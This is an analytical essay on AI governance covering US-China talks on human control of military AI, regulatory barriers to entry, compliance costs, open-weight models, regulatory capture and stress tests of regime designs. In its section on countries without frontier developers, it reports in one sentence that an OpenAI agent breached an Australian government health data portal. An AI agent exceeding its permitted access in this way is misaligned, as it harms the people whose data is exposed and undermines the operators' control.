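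Bessent added a more ambitious aim on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they came to use similar tests, each could at least understand the other's results, and the tests could form the basis of a certification scheme.

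Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the scope once as "any military decisions" and once as "major military actions", and the narrower wording would leave out most of what an army does. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge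 of military AI*. Monitoring would be very difficult because a human who approves every machine recommendation in two seconds is still technically involved.

Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent maintains that America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two countries can achieve much more together than they did in September, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

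*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a deliberately modest proposal, in which technical experts would exchange safety practices without negotiating anything like arms control or discussing export controls. This approach has the better chance of surviving the next dispute over chips, but it would not limit what either country builds. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so none of the four designs has a realistic prospect of American support while he is president. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

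### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no part in the US-China dialogue, although they share the risks. In 2026 Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. The dialogue's published terms would not entitle Australia to a warning.

The four designs would treat such countries differently. MAGIC's members would share the benefits, but countries that had not joined would also have to obey its ban on frontier training. In a venture like Intelsat, a country that contributed 1% of the money would get 1% of the votes. It might value guaranteed access to the models more than those votes, since a supplier could otherwise cut it off. MIRI's draft would let countries keep using existing AI but would require even a university with 17 H100s to register them.

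Certification gives each country a choice, but refusing could be expensive. Trager and colleagues base their proposal partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members but sets standards against money laundering that apply in more than 200 jurisdictions. Countries that fall short can end up on its "grey list". In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Many grey-listed countries had no vote on the standards. An AI organisation could penalise a country in the same way even if its only failing was a shortage of trained inspectors.

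Some countries without a frontier developer still have bargaining power. The Netherlands, as the home of ASML, could obstruct any agreement on chips. Malaysia hosts many of the data centres that inspectors would want to enter. Taiwan has bargaining power as the home of TSMC, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to its signing a treaty as a state.

Countries without such assets rely mostly on the UN for influence over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance open to all member states. Neither can stop a training run or compel anyone to share a model.

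A better agreement would match each country's obligations to its resources. A country with no large data centre could meet its duties by reporting chip imports, and richer members could pay for its inspectors. Decisions could require both a weighted majority and a majority of member countries, so that the states with frontier developers couldn't change the rules alone and the others couldn't impose rules on them. The treaty itself should guarantee access to models and prompt warning of incidents. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in exchange for a promise of disarmament talks with no deadline, and they are still waiting for disarmament.

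## Keeping entry open for small developers and open-weight models

Countries and companies outside the leading group can take part in AI by building smaller models or by running open-weight ones on their own computers. Opponents of safety rules often warn that the rules will close off both options. Nobody has a reliable count of how often safety or quality regulation has protected incumbents, but a few well-documented cases show how it can happen.

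### Forty years without a new trunk airline

A September 2026 column in Townhall attacked Amodei's call for outside audits by pointing to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 to control airline fares and routes. (The column's author, Erick Erickson, says that Claude wrote nearly all of it.) The sixteen "trunk" airlines that already flew the main routes kept their rights automatically. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) recounts that the Board never admitted another trunk airline, although traffic grew by 14–16% a year until the late 1970s. Mergers cut the sixteen to eleven. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a Heritage Foundation paper, counts 79 applications for trunk certificates after 1950, all unsuccessful. Another 86 airlines started flying without that certificate.

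The burden of proof did much to restrict entry. A new airline had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and a trunk airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. The cargo rules were similar. Bailey describes in *Air Transportation Deregulation* how the Board refused Federal Express permission to fly five larger aircraft in 1975, so the company flew many small ones side by side.

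Passengers paid for this protection. In 1974 the 338-mile flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost $18.75 on an airline that avoided the Board's control by flying only within California, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67 on a regulated airline. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) estimates that regulation raised fares by as much as 50–100%, yet the airlines did not earn consistently high profits. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by running too many half-empty flights.

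However, a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, handled aircraft safety. When Congress ended the Board's control over entry and fares in 1978, it left the safety rules in place. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited a Transportation Department study that found no evidence of more accidents in 1979. One year is a short test, but Borenstein and Rose also find little evidence in later research that economic and safety regulation affected each other much.

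The Board's record is therefore strong evidence against letting officials decide whether a market needs another competitor, but only weak evidence against letting them decide whether a product is safe. An AI permit law would repeat that mistake if it let an agency consider the financial health of existing companies, or the "orderly development" of the industry, as well as how dangerous a model is.

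### When customers choose the safest supplier

A rule can also favour large companies without any official deciding who may enter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, restricts how companies handle personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, posing as a user in France. They recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

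A week after enforcement began, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but concentration among advertising suppliers, the category regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% higher than before.

The study had no clean control group, and sites had been adding suppliers for years, which could explain part of the rebound. Weak enforcement could also explain some of it, because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The short-run result is more reliable, since three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

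A hospital liable for the AI model it uses might choose the biggest developer for the same reason. A public list of models that have passed a published test would make a smaller developer a less risky choice.

Regulation can also make entry cheaper, as it did with generic drugs. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug in the United States generally had to prove again that the drug was safe and effective. The Hatch-Waxman Act let it rely on the original maker's trials if it showed that its copy delivered the same drug to the body in the same way. This removed the expense of repeating those trials without lowering the safety standard. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that generics had grown from 19% of prescriptions in 1984 to 43% in 1996, though state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics also contributed.

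An AI law could similarly let a company that builds on a tested model test only what it has changed. But a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so the company would have to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities even after a small change.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what a strict draft of the Act would have cost developers of two sizes.

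| | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Total investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

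The larger developer invests 33 times as much as the smaller one but pays only 1.7 times as much for compliance, so the smaller developer's compliance costs are about 19 times as high relative to its investment. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, calls even the smaller developer's share negligible.

That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that the smaller developer spends €41 million on staff, as much as the larger one, and buys its chips. If it spent only €5 million on staff, compliance would cost about 3.4% of its investment. If it also rented chips at the $1.80 an hour used earlier, its training run would cost about $1.25 million and compliance would cost roughly 13% of its investment, treating euros and dollars as equal.

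Reporting alone takes much less work. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have made American developers of the largest models, and owners of the largest computing clusters, report to the Commerce Department every quarter. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the technology trade association CCIA, cites the department's estimate that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is 333 hours each, or about a sixth of one full-time job. CCIA still considered quarterly reports too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year.

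The danger is greater for companies with ordinary AI products. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) models a hypothetical start-up whose fixed compliance cost triples from 200,000 to 600,000, turning a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. Its revenue would be about 2 million. Official estimates of compliance costs vary widely for what the EU calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The same preprint cites an EU figure of €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office expects about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards.

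For a company trying to reach the frontier, computing power and staff cost far more than compliance. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that these costs do not close the wider market, because a developer can match today's best model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. These followers put pressure on the leaders' prices, so a safety rule harms competition most if it imposes duties written for the leaders on the followers.

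### The dispute over open weights

Many of those followers publish their weights. Howard's 2023 essay criticising licensing also argues for wide access. He points out that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer can't guarantee that it is safe, and he would regulate applications instead. He fears that licensing would concentrate power because people with full access to a model can do much more with it than customers who only see its answers.

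In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast non-proliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, with resilience, which makes society harder to harm regardless of who has it. They reject non-proliferation for much the same reasons they gave against licensing in 2023, and would put more of the defences where attacks arrive. A model writing a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email service can still block the fraudster's message.

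Open weights may do less for competition than their supporters hope. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) point out that open models still depend on the few companies that supply chips and cloud computing, and that dominant technology companies have used open-source systems before to entrench their position.

The main objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and add a filter for every user, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a safer version, and an attacker would keep the old one.

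How serious this is depends on how capable open models are. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in 2025. The gap may be larger in practice than benchmarks suggest if developers train their models to do well on the tests. But the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 was among those that matched Fable 5's exploit in Anthropic's tests. A company that restricts a new capability to trusted users may therefore give defenders only a few months' head start, unless the developers of open models hold back too.

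**Whether a few months is enough time to prepare defences depends on the danger.** Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, so resilience is a realistic strategy against much of the cyber risk. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. If an open model helped someone build a new pathogen, it could do damage well before defences were ready. The argument for resilience is therefore much weaker for biological weapons than for phishing.

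Developers may be able to publish weights without publishing the most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the knowledge when trained on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The method is promising for small models, but it does not yet justify trusting a much more capable model that can search the internet.

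### Ways to keep entry open, and their price in safety

**Duties that rise with risk** spare most small developers the heavier requirements. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every developer of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Only developers of models with systemic risk have the heavier duties described earlier. However, a small but dangerous model may stay in the lower tier until the Commission notices and designates it.

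Research exemptions let a university experiment without hiring a compliance team. They also give a careless developer an incentive to call its work research. A law could excuse researchers from fees and routine reports but still require them to secure dangerous models and report accidents.

With **subsidised testing**, the government pays for a small developer's evaluations. At The Future Society's price of €101,162 each, 50 external evaluations a year would cost about €5 million. American drug regulators similarly waive the application fee of over $4 million for a small company's first drug. This design does little harm to safety and may improve it, because developers who can't afford good tests would get them. But skilled testers are scarce, and if small developers fill their time, a more dangerous model may have to wait for testing.

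**Public compute** gives researchers and small companies time on government-funded machines. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. One project using all of them for a year at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold for a frontier model. In practice, many projects share the machine. Public compute at this scale can support safety research and smaller models, but it won't create a rival to OpenAI. Giving more people access to AI capabilities also carries risk. The operator can limit that risk by checking large projects before they start, but this gives whoever allocates the time some power over who may build.

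**Neutral access rules** would apply when a developer restricts a powerful model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Narechania and Sitaraman propose adapting the non-discrimination rules that govern railways and other utilities. For a restricted model, the developer could publish its security requirements, answer applications within 30 days and give written reasons for a refusal. An outside body would hear appeals, and a competitor that met the requirements would get the same terms as anyone else.

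Each additional user increases the risk of a leak. If every organisation with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking or misusing the model each month, the chance of at least one incident in a month would be 10.5% with the 111 organisations that officials approved for an earlier Mythos model. It would rise to about 15% with the 50 or so that Anthropic added. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and recording how people use the model. Neutral rules therefore shouldn't entitle anyone to the weights.

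**Delayed release of weights** gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer first see how people misuse a hosted version. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, but in August two graduate students published their own version of the largest model. A delay also puts open developers further behind. If they are already six months behind and must wait another six, their newest released models will always be a year behind. Competitors in countries without such a rule could publish in the meantime, so a delay makes most sense when few others can reproduce the capability.

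**Reviews for bias between business models** would check whether a rule that looks neutral suits only companies that keep their weights private. For example, a developer that publishes its weights could not comply with a duty to monitor every user. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the US reporting proposal, which would have required companies to report who owned and possessed a model's weights. Open-source projects do not fit ordinary ideas of ownership and possession.

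A reviewer could ask whether the rule could require an outcome instead, such as keeping a listed capability away from attackers. Open-weight models may still fail that test more often, because users can remove their safeguards and a fair evaluator has to test them without those safeguards. This is stricter, but it reflects a real difference in risk. Lawmakers would weaken safety if they used the review to drop every rule that affects open models more than closed ones.

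### Where open entry and strict control conflict

Most of these measures concern developers whose models are not especially dangerous, so keeping entry open to them hardly conflicts with safety. A start-up that makes a legal assistant, for example, doesn't need a model that can design pathogens, so a government can help it with testing and computing time without weakening any important safety control.

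Safety and open entry do conflict when the dangerous capability is the product. A security company may need a model that finds and exploits software flaws to compete with the leaders. Refusing it access protects the leaders from competition, but letting every such company have the weights would give attackers the same capability. Hosted access under neutral rules is a reasonable compromise for cybersecurity. It would not satisfy developers whose business depends on altering the model themselves, and some of them would lose out.

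Supervision also gets harder as the number of developers grows. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, acknowledges that more companies would make scrutiny of each project less reliable. The proposal relies on high training costs to keep the number small. An agency with too few inspectors would therefore have its own reason to prefer fewer developers. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by increasing the agency's budget as developers enter and forbidding it to refuse applications for lack of staff.

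When a model has a capability that could help someone kill many people, and no defence would be ready in time, it makes sense to keep the weights closed, even though this favours companies that sell hosted models. The restriction should name the capability, and anyone should be able to challenge the restriction with evidence that a defence now exists or that the same help is already freely available.

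## Testing a regime for capture and misuse

An agency that finds a few developers easier to supervise than many may protect the leading companies even if they don't ask for it. Companies often do ask, and the economist George Stigler explained why in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation and benefit most from it. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit for existing companies. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

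Interstate trucking was one of his examples. Companies filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew enormously. An industry can also use regulation against a rival industry. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

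### What would prove capture

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule creates winners, so anyone who looks for them will find them. They would require a claim of capture to do three things:

1. Set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
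3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

By this standard, an agency that turns newcomers away only because it is short of inspectors is not captured, although the newcomers suffer just as much. A company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture either. When large American companies stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust, the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public likes it or because Congress rarely changes anything. Anthropic could likewise have supported California's SB 53 because it was concerned about safety, wanted good publicity or hoped to burden rivals. Evidence that the company had pressed for a clause with no safety benefit would help distinguish these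 motives.

The approval of H200 chip sales to China comes closer to meeting the standard, because Nvidia's chief executive spent months lobbying for it. Someone would still have to show that the sales harmed the public and that his lobbying caused the approval.

Wallach's review of the book calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". The book's editors think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it, though they find the proof incomplete even in that case. The standard is sensible for a historian, but someone designing a regime can't wait for such proof before adding a safeguard.

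Capture can also weaken a rule or stop officials from enforcing it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it explains more of the plausible recent cases than barriers to entry do. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, which only reduces the rule's benefits. A rule can burden small companies and still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman gives drug approval as an example, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

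### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, held in January and February 2024. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they presented a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

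Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would let China win. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems came up in nine. The social or technical status of company executives and engineers came up in seven, as did the media.

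Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation to hold back competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy.

These numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how far it changed any law, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also took place before American states passed their frontier AI laws, so the experts were judging a debate rather than a working regime.

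A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, covers more material. It looked for signs of influence in news articles published around large AI events. The abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website reports 249 instances. The most common kinds were shaping public debate or research, and breaking or contesting existing laws. But a copyright dispute, for example, is far from proof that a company turned a regulator against the public.

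*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This is evidence against the idea that companies swamp regulators with research through public comments. About 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the paper's discussion, which suggests that businesses refer to their own research most often.

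Companies may save their best evidence for private meetings, which the study did not cover. Lobbying records show some of that activity. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. None of this links a particular meeting to a change in a law. A researcher could look for such a link by comparing drafts of a bill with dated records of who met its authors. New York would be a good place to start, because its governor negotiated the removal of a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

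### Warning signs once a regime is running

| Warning sign | What the regulator should publish | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers wait longer | Median days to a decision for incumbents and entrants, including applications still unanswered | Entrants send incomplete files |
| Refusals fall mainly on newcomers | Refusal rates for each group, and how many refusals a court or outside reviewer reverses | Entrants have worse safeguards |
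| Unexplained exemptions | Every exemption, who received it and why | The reason would help an attacker |
| Staff move to and from covered companies | The share of senior staff who do so within two years | Few other people have the skills |
| Dependence on company evidence | The share of decisions in which no outsider reproduced the main result | The regulator lacks staff or computing power |
| Missed dangers | Serious incidents that outsiders found first, involving models the regulator had cleared | Nobody had seen that kind of failure before |

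The last measure is needed to catch corrosive capture, because an agency that approved every model within a week would score very well on the first two. Dependence on company evidence will probably be the hardest sign to eliminate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies for it.

Frontier regulation also involves so few companies that these figures could be misleading. Suppose an agency decides 12 applications from incumbents and 8 from entrants in a year, and refuses one incumbent and three entrants. If refusals fell at random, entrants would still receive at least three of the four about 15% of the time. After three years of the same pattern, the chance of a result this lopsided would be below 1%, but some of the entrants might have gone out of business by then. An outside reviewer should therefore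 examine some refusals as they happen, with the applicant's name removed where possible.

Someone outside the agency should compile the figures. ProMarket suggests that a generally accepted index of capture could make officials think harder about industry influence, but notes a shortage of good measures and of qualified, unbiased people to apply them.

### Four stress tests

The four tests are:

- **Hostile executive:** a president or minister wants to stop a safe model from a company he dislikes.
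- **Captured agency:** officials favour the leading company, both by obstructing its rivals and by overlooking its risks.
- **Colluding developers:** the leading companies use safety as an excuse to compete less.
- **Reckless developer:** one company trains or uses a dangerous model despite warnings.

In the table, "no special regime" means existing federal law, such as export controls and antitrust law. The permit department follows the Sanders–Casar bill, and the court-only stop follows Anthropic's draft. The pacing agreement is voluntary, and its members admit outside evaluators. Each verdict describes how well the arrangement copes, with an asterisk if it rests mainly on judgement rather than on past events or the arrangement's terms.

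| Arrangement | Hostile executive | Captured agency | Colluding developers | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special regime | Weak | Partial* | Partial* | Weak |
| Permit department | Weak | Weak* | Partial* | Strong* |
| Court-only stop | Partial | Partial* | Partial* | Partial* |
| Pacing agreement | Weak | Partial* | Weak* | Weak |

**Hostile executive.** In 2026 officials used export and procurement law against Anthropic, even though no statute gave them general power over AI models. A pacing agreement would leave those laws in place. A permit department would give officials an easier way to block a company, since they could leave its application unanswered. Under a court-only stop, the government would have to persuade a judge first, but officials could still use export controls unless Congress prevented it.

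The Civil Aeronautics Board's record is evidence that a permit department could be captured, though the Board did not judge safety. Pressure on the department may also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry among the groups whose interests AI threatens.

With no special regime, there is no AI regulator to capture, but the chip-licensing office is still a target. If only a court can order a stop, newcomers have some protection because a captured agency would need evidence against them, but the public isn't protected from a company the agency favours, because under Anthropic's draft only the Commerce Department can ask for an order. A pacing agreement relies on evaluators instead of an agency, and their independence depends on who pays them and who can dismiss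 them.

**Colluding developers.** With or without a court-only stop, the threat of triple damages under antitrust law deters open agreements between developers, but secret ones are hard to prove. A permit department could bar cartel members from frontier work, but developers could also jointly lobby the department for standards that only they can meet. A pacing agreement gives companies regular meetings and a way to check that nobody is racing ahead, both of which a cartel would also want. Published minutes, a government observer and an expiry date could raise the pacing agreement's verdict to partial.

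Export controls can cut off a reckless developer's foreign users and employees, but they don't stop Americans from training a dangerous model or using it inside the company. A permit department could refuse a permit before the model exists, although its "strong" rating assumes that inspectors would find secret training. If only a court can stop the developer, an evaluator must notice the danger and a judge must act in time. A pacing agreement doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign.

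The court-only stop is the only arrangement with no weak verdicts, but it has no strong ones either. Someone who thinks training alone could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the permit despite the risk of abuse.

### One stop under different rules

Suppose a rule lets an official stop any release for 90 days, and the only appeal is to the official's own department. A captured official who wants to help the leading company can use the rule to keep a newcomer's safe model off the market for all 90 days, which is about as long as the leading developers were taking between updates in 2024. But if a dangerous model takes 60 days to repair, the same rule lets an honest official keep it offline until the repair is finished.

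If the order expires after 14 days and cannot be renewed, the newcomer loses only 14 days, but a dangerous model becomes available again 46 days before its developer finishes repairing it.

A different appeal route recovers most of that protection. Suppose a court must rule by day 14, can extend the stop to the full 90 days, and is right nine times out of ten. The newcomer is offline for an average of 14 + 0.1 × 76 = 21.6 days. A dangerous model is available unrepaired for an average of 0.1 × 46 = 4.6 days. Compared with automatic expiry, the newcomer is offline about a week longer, and the public's exposure falls by nine-tenths.

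The result depends on the judge's independence. If the judge sided with the official in half of the cases involving safe models, the newcomer would lose an average of 52 days. The deadline matters too. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Anthropic's supply-chain case refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The court did not rule on the designation until late September. Court review can also favour rich companies. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2016) lists the threat of judicial review among the ways industries influence regulators, so an agency might avoid stopping a company that can afford a long lawsuit.

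A voting rule can help the newcomer before the case reaches court. Suppose the stop lapses after three days unless two of three reviewers confirm it. The official controls one reviewer, and the other two each independently make mistakes 10% of the time. Both clear the safe model in 81% of cases, so the newcomer's average loss falls to 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 21.6 = 6.5 days. However, even three honest reviewers would fail to confirm 2.8% of justified stops, which raises the average exposure to a dangerous model from 4.6 days to 6.1.

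If officials stop equal numbers of safe and dangerous models, the vote is worthwhile unless a day with a dangerous model does more than about ten times as much harm as a day without a safe one. Counting days doesn't work for open-weight models, because publication is permanent. A law could therefore keep a stop on publishing weights in force until the judge rules, even if the reviewers don't confirm it. A wrongly targeted open-weight developer would then wait up to 14 days instead of three.

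None of these changes would help if the official protected the leading company by never stopping its dangerous model. A law could let an accredited evaluator apply directly to the court if the agency did nothing within 72 hours of a warning. An evaluator with ties to a rival might abuse that right, so the judge should be able to dismiss a weak application before the model is stopped.
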